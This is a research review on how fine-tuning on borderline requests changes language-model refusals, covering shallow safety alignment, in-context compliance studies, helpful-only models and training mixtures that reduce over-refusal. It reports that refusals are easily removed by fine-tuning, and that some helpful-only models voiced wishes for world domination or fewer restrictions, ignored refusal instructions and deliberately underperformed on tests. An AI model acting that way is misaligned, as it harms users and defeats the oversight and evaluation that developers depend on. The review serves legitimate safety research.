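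In another experiment that bears more directly on harmful compliance, they reduced the weight of the harmful examples in ordinary fine-tuning and kept the other data the same. At three quarters of the original weight, unsafe replies on the four sets rose from 11 to 33. At half the weight they rose to 63, and the model was much less safe than before any training. The refusals in the harmful examples had evidently been offsetting damage from the other examples. Those included both ordinary instructions and borderline requests, so either could have caused the damage.

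### Why the first few words matter

A reply's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token contributes separately to the gradient. The contribution is largest for the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. Suppose the model is likely to refuse, and gives "Here", the first token of the target reply, a probability of 0.02. The loss gradient for that token's score is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. If the model gives a later token in the target reply a probability of 0.9, the gradient for its score is only −0.1.

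Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes these opening tokens. They compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their base models from before safety training. On harmful replies, the models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less later.

Starting the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" made even the base models mostly safe. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% in the Gemma one. Models evidently learn from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed on standard tests largely by making them more likely to start with one.

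That makes refusal easy to overwrite. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens of the replies. Harmless data also had most of its effect early. Training on SAMSum conversation summaries raised the ASR to 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model tended to start with a friendly opening such as "Sure", while the training replies began directly with the content, and that the large updates needed to correct this also disrupted refusals.

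Borderline requests could produce an even more relevant correction. The model gives a refusal high probability, and training raises the probability of beginning an answer instead, which is the same change that would start a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues found that, just before the reply, refused harmless requests have activations close to those of refused harmful ones. Both factors in the gradient product could therefore be large at the first token, where the further assumption seems most plausible. This is an inference from separate experiments, not a measured result.

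Qi and colleagues tested how much the opening of an answer matters by limiting how far fine-tuning could change its first five tokens. After training on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with this limit, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. After training on SAMSum, it was 3.2%, compared with 23.4%.

The SAMSum result is weaker evidence for the constraint than it looks, because the constrained training also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Ordinary fine-tuning with this gradual start had an attack success rate of 3.8%, while constrained training without it had a rate of 23.1%. Avoiding large early steps therefore explains nearly all of the improvement on SAMSum. On the harmful examples, the gradual start did not help by itself, so the constraint mattered there.

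*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) traces the same weakness to the training data, where refusals almost always come at the start of the reply. Across 800 queries from six kinds of attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 478 times within the first five tokens and only twice after that. The paper proposes decoupled refusal training, which teaches a model to stop and refuse at any point in a harmful reply. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, this reduced the average attack success rate across the six attacks from 34.9% to 2.2%.

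Later work supports the basic finding. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to token-by-token training, where early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change the early tokens and leave later predictions close to those of the base model.

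But a model's activations can still indicate harm after the opening of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply and reads the activations there. The further a harmful reply had gone, the more easily a linear classifier could detect it.

The decision to answer or refuse can also come after the opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it writes an explicit decision token, which controls the reply. The effect of training is spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision, not at a refusal phrase. Training such a model to answer borderline requests could correct a mistaken assessment of a harmless request, or it could make the model answer regardless of its assessment.

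## Does the model learn a general habit of complying?

Training a model to answer borderline requests probably doesn't teach it a general habit of complying. One explanation for why compliance might spread to harmful requests is that examples of compliance push the model towards being an assistant that answers everything. Experiments that put such examples in a model's context contradict the simplest version of this idea. Training on openly harmful requests does change other behaviour besides refusal, but borderline training doesn't include those requests.

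### Examples as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its pretraining text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of training on a reply to a request, they ask what sort of character would reply that way, because in their account training makes the Assistant more like that character.

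This would explain emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security flaws into code unasked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the user's prompt asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the broad effect disappears.

On this account, the kind of request should matter a great deal. Suppose the Assistant could be either careful or indiscriminate. A reply y to a request x multiplies the odds that it is indiscriminate by

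P(y | x, indiscriminate) / P(y | x, careful).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the indiscriminate character answers everything, while the careful one answers 95% of pseudo-harmful requests, 50% of dual-use requests and 1% of harmful ones. One answered pseudo-harmful request then multiplies the odds in favor of the indiscriminate character by only 1.05, compared with 2 for a dual-use request and 100 for a harmful one. After ten examples, the odds rise about 1.7-fold with pseudo-harmful requests and about a thousandfold with dual-use ones. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows why answering a question about a Python process need not suggest an assistant that answers anything.

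### Harmless and harmful examples in one context

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested how models respond to examples of compliance in the prompt, without any training. They placed up to 128 answered requests, some harmless and some harmful, in the context as earlier turns of a conversation. They then asked one of 1,404 harmful queries from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and WildGuard's test set, running each query twice with different examples. They used the WildGuard classifier to count replies that were not refusals, so their compliance rate does not measure how much harm a reply could do.

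They compared three hypotheses about the probability P of compliance, where N_b is the number of harmless examples and N_h the number of harmful ones:

- Total count: P depends only on N_b + N_h. The model picks up a general rule that the assistant complies, whatever the request.
- Harmful count: P depends only on N_h. The model already answers harmless requests, so seeing more of them adds nothing.
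- Joint count: P depends on both numbers separately. Harmless examples may raise harmful compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the share that were harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total from 4 to 128. Compliance changed little in GPT-OSS-20B, but the differences were also significant with 32 or more examples. So harmless and harmful examples affected compliance differently in all four models.

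They then fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1).

A positive β₂ means amplification and a negative one means dilution. The last column below shows how 32 harmless examples would change a compliance rate of 30%, calculated from the coefficients using natural logarithms.

| Model | β₂ | Rate after adding 32 harmless examples |
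|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1782 | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.2010 | 18% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, final | −0.0118 (not significant) | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.0319 | 32% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.0919 | 37% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, after DPO | −0.0114 (not significant) | 29% |

Harmless examples made Llama and Gemma refuse more often, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned a general habit of complying. With 48 harmless and 16 harmful examples in the context, Llama's compliance rate was 10.5 percentage points below the 33.8% it had with no examples, so the harmless examples outweighed the harmful ones. Gemma's compliance still rose by roughly 30 points with a similar mixture, so the harmless examples only weakened the effect of the harmful ones in that model.

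Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce a "helpful and harmless" character. The results fit this explanation, but Dai and Patel did not compare the harmless examples with unrelated text of the same length, so the cause could be something simpler. In the three models that the examples affected, the examples closest to the final query generally had the most influence, which a simple tally of evidence about a fixed character would not produce.

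Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that harmless examples made Llama models comply with harmful requests more often, though the models were also given an instruction that already pushed them to comply.

### When the harmless examples come from OR-Bench

The harmless examples in the main experiment were everyday conversations from UltraChat, which the model would have answered anyway. In an appendix, Dai and Patel replaced them with requests from OR-Bench, the closest match to borderline data. Compliance again rose with the share of harmful examples in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, and the total-count hypothesis again failed at nearly every total. In GPT-OSS-20B, the hypothesis failed only with 64 or 128 examples. Harmless rewrites of harmful requests, which kept the original sentence structure, gave the same trend in the three more susceptible models.

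Dai and Patel conclude that the models respond to whether the request is harmful, not to its topic or wording. The OR-Bench test supports a narrower claim, that training on answered borderline requests affects the models differently from training on answered harmful ones. When the total number of examples is fixed, raising the harmful share adds harmful examples and removes borderline ones, so both the harmful-count and joint-count hypotheses can explain the rise in harmful compliance. Dai and Patel do not report OR-Bench's β₂, which would show whether borderline examples themselves raise or lower harmful compliance.

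The OR-Bench examples may also have been less borderline than they seem, because models rarely refuse many of the prompts in the full set. The model learns little more from an answer to such a prompt than from an answer in UltraChat.

### The effect of training stage

Dai and Patel found the clearest sign of a general habit when they repeated the experiment on published checkpoints from different stages of OLMo's training. Training on harmless examples increased compliance with harmful requests in the checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning, but not in those saved after DPO or the final reinforcement learning stage.

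Dai and Patel call preference optimization the critical stage for this change, possibly because DPO also trains the model against worse replies. With harmful requests, that contrast could teach the model which kinds of help to withhold. But the stages also use different data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the preference data for the model's reasoning versions include safety prompts. If the checkpoints here were trained on similar data, those prompts could explain the change just as well as the training method.

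DPO is not reliably protective either, since it increased harmful compliance in Xiao and Aranguri's study of OLMo 2. The in-context result also can't show that the supervised checkpoint would lose more of its refusals if a developer trained it on borderline requests, because examples in a context don't change the weights. There is some reason to expect a similar effect from training, since Marks and colleagues cite evidence that prompting and training involve the same internal representations when they bring out traits such as "evil". Whether that holds for compliance with borderline requests is an open question.

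### Training away refusals on one topic

If models learned a general habit of complying, training away refusals on one topic should reduce refusals on other topics by similar amounts. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) trained two models to stop refusing harmful requests about either cybersecurity or "safety", the paper's label for a broad set of dangerous requests from several benchmarks. The training method lowers the probability of the model's own refusals without supplying answers to replace them. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

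| Model and training | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity | Harmless XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 67 | 94 | 96.5 | 100 | 42 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 64 | 94.5 | 99 | 44.5 |
| Safety | 10 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 96.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 51.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 10 | 91 | 94.5 | 100 | 47 |
| Safety | 13 | 18.3 | 62 | 71 | 10.5 |

Refusal fell much more on some topics than on others. After cybersecurity training, Mistral answered nearly all the cybersecurity requests but still refused almost all the requests about bias and toxicity, and it refused slightly more harmless requests than before. The effect of training on the safety requests spread much further to other topics. However, those requests covered a wider range of subjects, and for Qwen the researchers trained all the weights on safety but used LoRA for cybersecurity, so the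 topic may not be the only cause of the difference.

Mushtaq and colleagues link the spread to overlap between topics in the untrained model's activations. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the safety requests, while the safety direction overlapped with every other topic. With only two training topics, this evidence is suggestive at best.

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers produced a broadly similar pattern. A model can therefore refuse less often on other topics even when it sees no examples of compliance. A shared refusal mechanism explains this result more simply than the idea that penalising refusals makes the Assistant a less cautious character, though that is still possible.

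### Models trained to comply with everything

The extreme case is a helpful-only model, which developers train to comply with every request for purposes such as measuring its dangerous capabilities. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 post from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, examines what else changes in such models. The researchers tested several existing ones, including Jinx 32B (a version of Qwen3-32B) and helpful-only versions of Claude.

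In some models, much more than refusal had changed. Jinx suggested dangerous or criminal actions in reply to harmless questions and sometimes wrote that it wanted to dominate the world. Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally wrote that it wanted fewer restrictions so it could help users better. Most of the models agreed with users who described delusions, and most still answered harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse. Many also answered distressed users' questions without expressing sympathy.

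To test whether the training caused these changes, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on maths problems and on harmful requests with compliant answers, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Many of the same changes appeared. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data in a supervised control, harmful compliance stayed low and the extreme misbehaviour did not appear. The changes therefore depended on the harmful examples, not just on further training.

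They then added two kinds of data that described a consistent helpful-only character. One was questions and answers about a written constitution for the model, which they used in both training stages. The other was synthetic documents based on that constitution. Models with these additions misbehaved less on unrelated questions and followed instructions to refuse more often, while still complying with harmful requests by default. But the models still often agreed with delusions, and those trained on the documents more often deliberately underperformed on arithmetic tests when a good score would count against a goal in their instructions.

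This fits the idea that character matters, since two models can comply with the same harmful requests and behave quite differently elsewhere. A commenter on the post reported informally that enthusiastic or explicitly obedient answers to harmful requests caused much more misalignment than plain instructions did. But giving a model a good character in advance may not protect it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad advice, regardless of what they had learned about AI in pretraining.

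Training a model to answer every request does not always make it misbehave broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a helpful-only GPT-4o. OpenAI had filtered refusals out of its training data and then rewarded it for answering every query. The model scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not misaligned in general.

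None of this settles the question for borderline requests, because all these models learned to answer openly harmful ones. The control used ordinary harmless data, not harmless requests that the model refused. In another experiment from the helpful-only post, researchers taught base models to follow instructions using only harmless maths conversations. The models then followed instructions on other subjects, but some of them often refused harmful requests. A model can therefore learn to be generally helpful without learning to answer everything.

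### A change of character or only of opening words?

A model that starts answering harmful requests may still have the same character. Jinx and helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 often described their harmful answers as inappropriate when users asked about them. The training seems to have suppressed refusals but left much of the models' original behaviour in place.

*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives more direct evidence for a shallow change. The researchers used only harmless tasks to train a link that passes information from one model's internal states to another model, and they left the receiving model's weights unchanged. The probability that the receiving model began its reply to a harmful request with a refusal was 0.820 without a link, 0.943 with an untrained link and 0.289 with the trained link. Forcing just the first word to be "Sorry" reversed 95% of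 the trained link's effect, and forcing a five-token refusal opening reduced the compliance score from 31.1% to zero.

The researchers suggest that training on harmless tasks consistently rewards starting the task and never rewards starting a refusal. This explanation doesn't require the model's character to change, and training on borderline requests would reward the same thing. But the experiment trained a link between models, not the weights of a chat model. After ordinary harmless fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues forced responses to begin with a refusal, but this removed only about half of the harmful compliance.

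If training on borderline requests changes the model's character, unrelated behaviour should change too. For example, the model should be more likely to agree with delusions or to ignore a system prompt that tells it to refuse harmful requests. If training changes only how the model begins its answers, that behaviour should stay much the same, and forcing its answers to begin with a refusal should restore most of the refusals.

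## Can the right mix of training data keep the change local?

Training on borderline answers together with refusals of similar harmful requests can keep most of the change local, at least in models with up to eight billion parameters. The model usually still becomes somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests. In the best-documented case, it failed to refuse about one more harmful request for every seven false refusals that the added data removed. Most of these experiments also start with models that rarely refuse, so they are better evidence about how to teach a narrow boundary than about how to move an existing one.

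### Meta's mixtures for Llama 3

Meta used this kind of mixture for Llama 3, its 2024 family of open models. It collected adversarial requests that the model should refuse and closely similar borderline requests that the model should answer helpfully. One borderline example was a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend.

Meta used both kinds of request in supervised fine-tuning, with a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more challenging risk areas. It also used both in the preference pairs for DPO, and found that the pairs were particularly effective when the two replies had almost nothing in common in an embedding space, where a model represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

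Meta compared training mixtures by plotting the rate of replies that broke its safety policy against the rate of false refusals. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar safety. The larger model also balanced the two errors better, which Meta attributes to its being better at telling adversarial requests from borderline ones. If so, experiments on small models may overstate how much training on borderline requests increases harmful replies in large ones.

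But Meta did not publish a comparison with and without the borderline examples, and its test prompts are private. The plot shows that the mixture and model size matter, but it doesn't show how much the borderline examples contributed or whether they made any harmful replies more likely.

### Borderline answers that include warnings

Zhang and colleagues released the FalseReject test along with a training set of about 15,000 borderline requests and answers. They used the training set to fine-tune five base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns when borderline answers are part of its first instruction training, but it can't show whether they erode existing refusals.

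Each model was trained on 12,000 general examples, either alone or with 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The general examples came from either Tulu 3 (a broad collection of tasks) or OpenThoughts (problems with long written reasoning). The table gives the share of acceptable replies for the two largest models. A safe partial answer is acceptable for any request, as is a refusal of a harmful request or a full answer to a borderline one.

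| Model and training data | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: SORRY-Bench | Borderline: OR-Bench hard | Borderline: FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tulu 3 | 100% | 91.8% | 53.3% | 65.5% |
| With FalseReject | 100% | 94.7% | 77.5% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Tulu 3 | 100% | 94.7% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| With FalseReject | 100% | 95.6% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenThoughts | 32.3% | 44.4% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
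| With FalseReject | 100% | 96.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenThoughts | 17.1% | 32.9% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| With FalseReject | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

The models trained on Tulu 3 alone handled harmful requests safely but refused many borderline ones, so the Tulu 3 data evidently taught them to refuse. Adding FalseReject reduced over-refusal without making the two larger models less safe. Across all five models and four harmful test sets, safety fell by at most one percentage point.

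The OpenThoughts results are more surprising. Those models had learned to answer almost everything, but adding 1,300 examples of borderline requests, all meant to be harmless, made them much safer by making them more cautious about harmful requests.

The replies probably explain this. A FalseReject reply distinguishes safe from unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe ones, and warns about the others. A model can learn from these replies to withhold harmful details as well as to help. Zhang and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on the same requests with plain answers, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the replies.

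Their measure counts a safe partial answer as acceptable for both kinds of request, so a model that gave every user a cautious partial answer could score 100% in every column without distinguishing harmful requests from borderline ones. The scores support the claim that the models withheld harmful content and refused less, but not that they became better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

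Some of what the Tulu 3 models learned was also specific to FalseReject's style of request. Their scores rose by 34 and 41 percentage points on FalseReject's test, compared with 24 and 20 points on the hard subset of OR-Bench.

### Harmless counterparts and their price

López-Ávila and colleagues tested the effect of closely matched requests more directly. Training Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation had made it over-cautious, so they generated harmless counterparts to the harmful requests. In one test pair, the harmless request is about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one is for an argument that its enforcement of that policy was malicious.

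They added 4,986 of the harmless counterparts to a mixture that already contained 32,405 harmful requests with refusals. The 1,539 test pairs came from the same generator but a separate set of requests. As the first section reported, the model then refused fewer requests on both sides of the pairs. In numbers of requests, the change was:

- 1,539 × (0.3294 − 0.0416) ≈ 443 fewer false refusals
- 1,539 × (0.9188 − 0.8772) ≈ 64 more harmful requests that the model did not refuse

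That works out to about seven fewer false refusals for each additional harmful request the model doesn't refuse. The test has equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, but real traffic may not. If only 1% of the requests near this boundary were harmful, then over 10,000 requests the model would make about 2,850 fewer false refusals and fail to refuse four more harmful requests, a ratio of nearly 700 to one. A developer who considers failing to refuse a harmful request 100 times as bad as a false refusal would reject the trade at seven to one but accept it at 700 to one.

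The ratio also varied between experiments. In a later comparison, which used a different set of refusals and longer training, adding the harmless counterparts removed about 743 of Qwen3-8B's false refusals and about 45 of its refusals of harmful requests, a ratio of 17 to one. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, the figures were about 820 and 68, or 12 to one. Both models started with more false refusals than the model in the main comparison, so the added data had more to correct.

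The drop in false refusal is much clearer than the drop in refusal of harmful requests. When López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three training recipes with another random seed, refusal of harmful requests differed by up to 3.1 percentage points and refusal of harmless ones by up to 6.5 points. The 28.8-point drop in false refusal is far larger than the differences between seeds, but the 4.2-point drop on harmful requests is only slightly larger. Still, refusal of harmful requests fell in all three comparisons, so that drop is probably real.

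The test counts refusals, not harmful content, and many developers would allow a model to write an argument against a border policy. The result shows that a model can learn a fine distinction within one topic. It is weaker evidence about requests for dangerous technical help, where the difference between harmless and harmful may be how much detail the reply gives.

### Training that holds a model to its earlier answers

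López-Ávila and colleagues' harmless data did not teach the model to answer requests that it used to refuse. They trained on the harmful requests by the usual method, making refusals more probable. For a harmless request x with reply y, they instead minimised

Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ),

where p₀ gives the original model's predictions for the next token, p_θ gives those of the model in training, and y₍<ₜ₎ is the reply up to that point. The KL divergence measures how far one set of predictions is from the other. It is zero when they are identical, so this part of the training has no effect until the refusal examples start to change how the model handles harmless requests. It then pulls the model back towards its original predictions.

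This objective can prevent new over-refusal but can't remove existing over-refusal. If the original model refused a request 90% of the time, it would preserve most of those refusals. Qwen3-8B refused very few safe requests before the political training, so there was little over-refusal to remove. The experiment therefore tests whether harmless data can confine new refusals to their target. A developer who wants to reverse existing refusals would need different target answers.

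The table shows results after twelve passes through the data, averaged over two random seeds except for the untrained model. Its last column is the average share of unsafe replies on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which cover harms unrelated to politics.

| Training data | Political manipulation refused | Harmful requests in pairs refused | Harmless requests in pairs refused | Safe XSTest requests refused | Unsafe replies, general tests |
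|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | not reported | not reported | 2.0% | 26.3% |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 95.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and general harmless requests | 76.0% | 89.8% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Refusals, general harmless requests and counterparts | 74.8% | 87.4% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

The refusal-only model was safe on general harms largely because it refused so many requests. Adding general harmless requests to the mixture stopped the model from refusing most of XSTest's safe requests, but unsafe replies rose most of the way back to their original rate. Refusal of political manipulation fell much less. In this experiment, the refusals in the mixture mainly protected against harm on the topic they covered, so a developer concerned about other harms would need to include refusals for those too.

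These mixtures differ in several ways, so the smaller gaps between rows mean little. For example, the refusal-only run used a fuller set of refusals than the other two, and the runs in the last two rows used different replies to the general harmless requests.

The counterparts themselves had a very local effect, correcting false refusals on similar political requests but doing almost nothing for ambiguous wording elsewhere. In the comparison that gave 17 to one, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on safe XSTest requests stayed at 13.2%, and its rate of unsafe replies on the general tests fell only from 18.5% to 18.2%.

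### Do dangerous-looking harmless requests raise harmful compliance?

To address that wider problem, López-Ávila and colleagues generated 11,955 harmless requests containing dangerous-looking words, such as "shoot" in a competitive game or "liquidate" applied to a company's assets. Their paper is inconsistent about the effect on safety. According to the main text, adding these requests to refusal-only training reduced both over-refusal and unsafe replies, but according to a figure caption, harmful compliance rose from near zero.

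The appendix supports the caption. When the training data contained only refusals, about 0.2% of replies on the general tests were unsafe, so the rate had almost no room to fall, and it varied by only about half a percentage point within a training run. In ten runs whose data included either the dangerous-looking requests or general harmless requests with the model's own replies, the rate varied by an average of 10.5 points within a run. A rate can't go below zero, so in a run with that much variation, at least 10.5% of replies must have been unsafe at some point.

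This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the dangerous-looking requests, because the group of ten also contains runs without them. But a rise from near zero is much more plausible than a fall. Such a rise is a loss of the extra safety that refusal training had added, and doesn't show that the model became less safe than it was originally.

These requests also don't test the effect of training a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Although they looked dangerous, the original model, Qwen3-8B, already answered all but 63 of the 12,018, so they were hardly borderline for it. López-Ávila and colleagues kept only the requests it answered.

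### How close should the harmless requests be?

Xue and colleagues traced over-refusal to harmless wording in the harmful training requests, which suggests a simple way to make harmless counterparts. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each request and keep as much of the rest as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting the documents out legally and securely. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it.

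They then compared 248 of these stripped requests with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, each set combined with the same harmful requests and refusals. Most of their starting models were "uncensored" versions, which other developers had modified to rarely refuse. The table gives the results of supervised fine-tuning. ASR here is the share of replies without a refusal phrase.

| Model and harmless training data | OR-Bench hard refused | Harmless JailbreakBench refused | GSM8K maths refused | ASR on SORRY-Bench |
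|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 uncensored, before training | 16.8% | 10% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Alpaca | 99.9% | 96% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Stripped requests | 59.2% | 56% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 uncensored, before training | 10.4% | 6% | 0% | 90.7% |
| Alpaca | 99.6% | 90% | 30.4% | 0.5% |
| Stripped requests | 51.6% | 75% | 0% | 4.9% |

Both mixtures taught the models to refuse most harmful requests. Models trained on the stripped requests answered far more harmless ones, with about one ninetieth as many training examples, but harmful requests also succeeded somewhat more often. Over-refusal remained well above its starting level on most tests. Xue and colleagues describe their method as bringing refusals below the baseline, but their results show this for only a few combinations of model and test.

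To test whether similarity to the harmful data matters, they trained on versions of the stripped requests that were reworded to be progressively less similar to it. With the most similar version, Llama 3 refused 21.1% of harmless requests from Koala, a set of general conversations, and failed to refuse 8.0% of SORRY-Bench. The figures were 54.6% and 3.5% with a less similar version, and 60.3% and 4.2% with the least similar. This is the best evidence here that close matching affects both errors, because the harmless training requests all came from the same source. Most of the change came with the first reduction in similarity, which suggests that useful counterparts have to stay quite close to the harmful requests.

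One test is more relevant to developers who want to loosen existing refusals, because it started from an ordinary safety-trained Llama 2 chat model. After training with the stripped requests, the model refused 39% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, down from 56%, but 55.3% of the hard OR-Bench requests, up from 4.9%. The 4.9% figure is doubtful, because other studies found that Llama-2-7b-chat failed to comply with 70% or more of these requests. It is therefore unclear whether the training increased over-refusal on OR-Bench.

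### Separating the requests before safety training

Another option is to teach the model to represent borderline and harmful requests differently before it learns to refuse. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this DCR (Discernment via Contrastive Refinement) in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They first trained the model on 250 safe requests from XSTest and 500 harmful requests from another collection. A contrastive loss made activations at a layer near the middle of the network more similar for requests of the same kind and less similar for requests of different kinds. They froze the later layers during this stage. They then applied ordinary safety training, using 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

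The reasoning follows from the gradient calculation in the previous sections. Let K(x′, x) measure how strongly a training step on request x changes the model's prediction for x′. With the later layers frozen, and under assumptions that include an approximately linear response, Lu and colleagues derive

‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c · h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + Δ,

where h is the activations at the chosen layer, Q weights their similarity, c is a constant and Δ is a small error. Making the activations less similar lowers the right-hand side. But this is an upper limit, and a lower limit doesn't guarantee that K itself falls. The stronger evidence is their measurement on 25 requests of each kind, which found that K between harmful and borderline requests was substantially lower after the contrastive stage.

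They compared DCR with safety training alone and with safety training that included answers to XSTest's safe requests. The table shows average compliance on the other four borderline test sets, calculated from the reported rates. It leaves out XSTest because two of the three methods trained on its safe requests. The last column covers 938 harmful requests.

| Model and training | Compliance, four borderline sets | Safe replies to harmful requests |
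|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety training | 77.5% | 72% |
| With borderline answers added | 77.5% | 77% |
| DCR, then safety training | 88.3% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety training | 72.0% | 95% |
| With borderline answers added | 77.5% | 95% |
| DCR, then safety training | 88.0% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety training | 81.8% | 93% |
| With borderline answers added | 81.8% | 91% |
| DCR, then safety training | 91.5% | 91% |

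Simply adding answers to borderline requests had little effect on safety in the two larger models and improved it in the smallest one. But it also did little to reduce over-refusal on new requests. The 250 answers made up just over 1% of the data, and Llama-3-8B still refused 16% of the XSTest requests whose answers it had been trained on. The loss in safety may have been small because the model learned little from those answers.

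DCR reduced over-refusal much more at a similar level of safety. But Lu and colleagues gave it 500 harmful requests that the other methods did not use, so the separation of activations may not explain the whole improvement. DCR also lowered Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a science question test, from 45% to 39%, and a judge model preferred the DCR-trained model's replies to those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 46% of the time. All three models were base models, so DCR reduced the over-refusal that safety training would otherwise have caused, rather than reversing refusals that a chat model had already learned.

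### Pairing, proportion and the source of the replies

Pairing harmful requests with close harmless counterparts is the best-supported way to keep the change local. The similarity test suggests that closeness matters, and the harmless political counterparts mainly affected similar requests. But both main comparisons leave other explanations open. Xue and colleagues' two sets of harmless data differed in size as well as content, and López-Ávila and colleagues did not compare their counterparts with an equal number of unrelated harmless requests added to the same mixture.

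The evidence on proportion is thinner, although the balance between refusals and answers clearly matters. Xue and colleagues controlled it with a weight α in the training loss:

loss = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless answers).

With the weight on refusals (α) set to 1, the uncensored Llama 3 refused all of the stripped requests, up from 3.6% before training. Lowering α to 0.2 removed some of this over-refusal, but the model still refused 71.4% of the requests. In the experiment behind GOAL, the gradient-projection method, halving the weight on harmful examples also caused many more unsafe replies.

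A ratio that works in one setup may not work in another. Xue and colleagues' Llama 3 model refused nearly every hard OR-Bench request after training on refusals and about 22,000 Alpaca examples. Lu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B complied with 59% of the hard OR-Bench requests after training on 1,000 refusals and 20,000 Alpaca examples. The two studies differ in their starting models, refusal data and loss weights, so the number of ordinary examples alone is a poor guide to how often a model will refuse. None of the published studies cited here varied only the ratio of answered borderline requests to refused harmful ones.

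The source of the replies also seems to matter. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another source's replies to general harmless requests with Qwen3-8B's own, and refusal of safe XSTest requests fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, or from 25.2% to 4.4% with a different set of refusals. Unsafe replies rose modestly. Unlike the old replies, the new ones had also passed an automatic check for refusals, which could have contributed to the drop. But the same check made no significant difference when applied to the harmless counterparts, whose replies already came from the model. The source is therefore the more likely cause, although the two sets of requests were different.

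The wording of refusals in the training data affects over-refusal even when the mixture contains no borderline answers. Kim and Kim replaced the stock refusal in their safety data with 15 different phrasings and kept the explanations that followed. Models trained on this data answered more pseudo-harmful requests than models trained with the stock refusal, but fewer than models trained on the explanations alone. So repeating one phrase accounts for part of the over-refusal, and including an explicit refusal seems to account for some of the rest.

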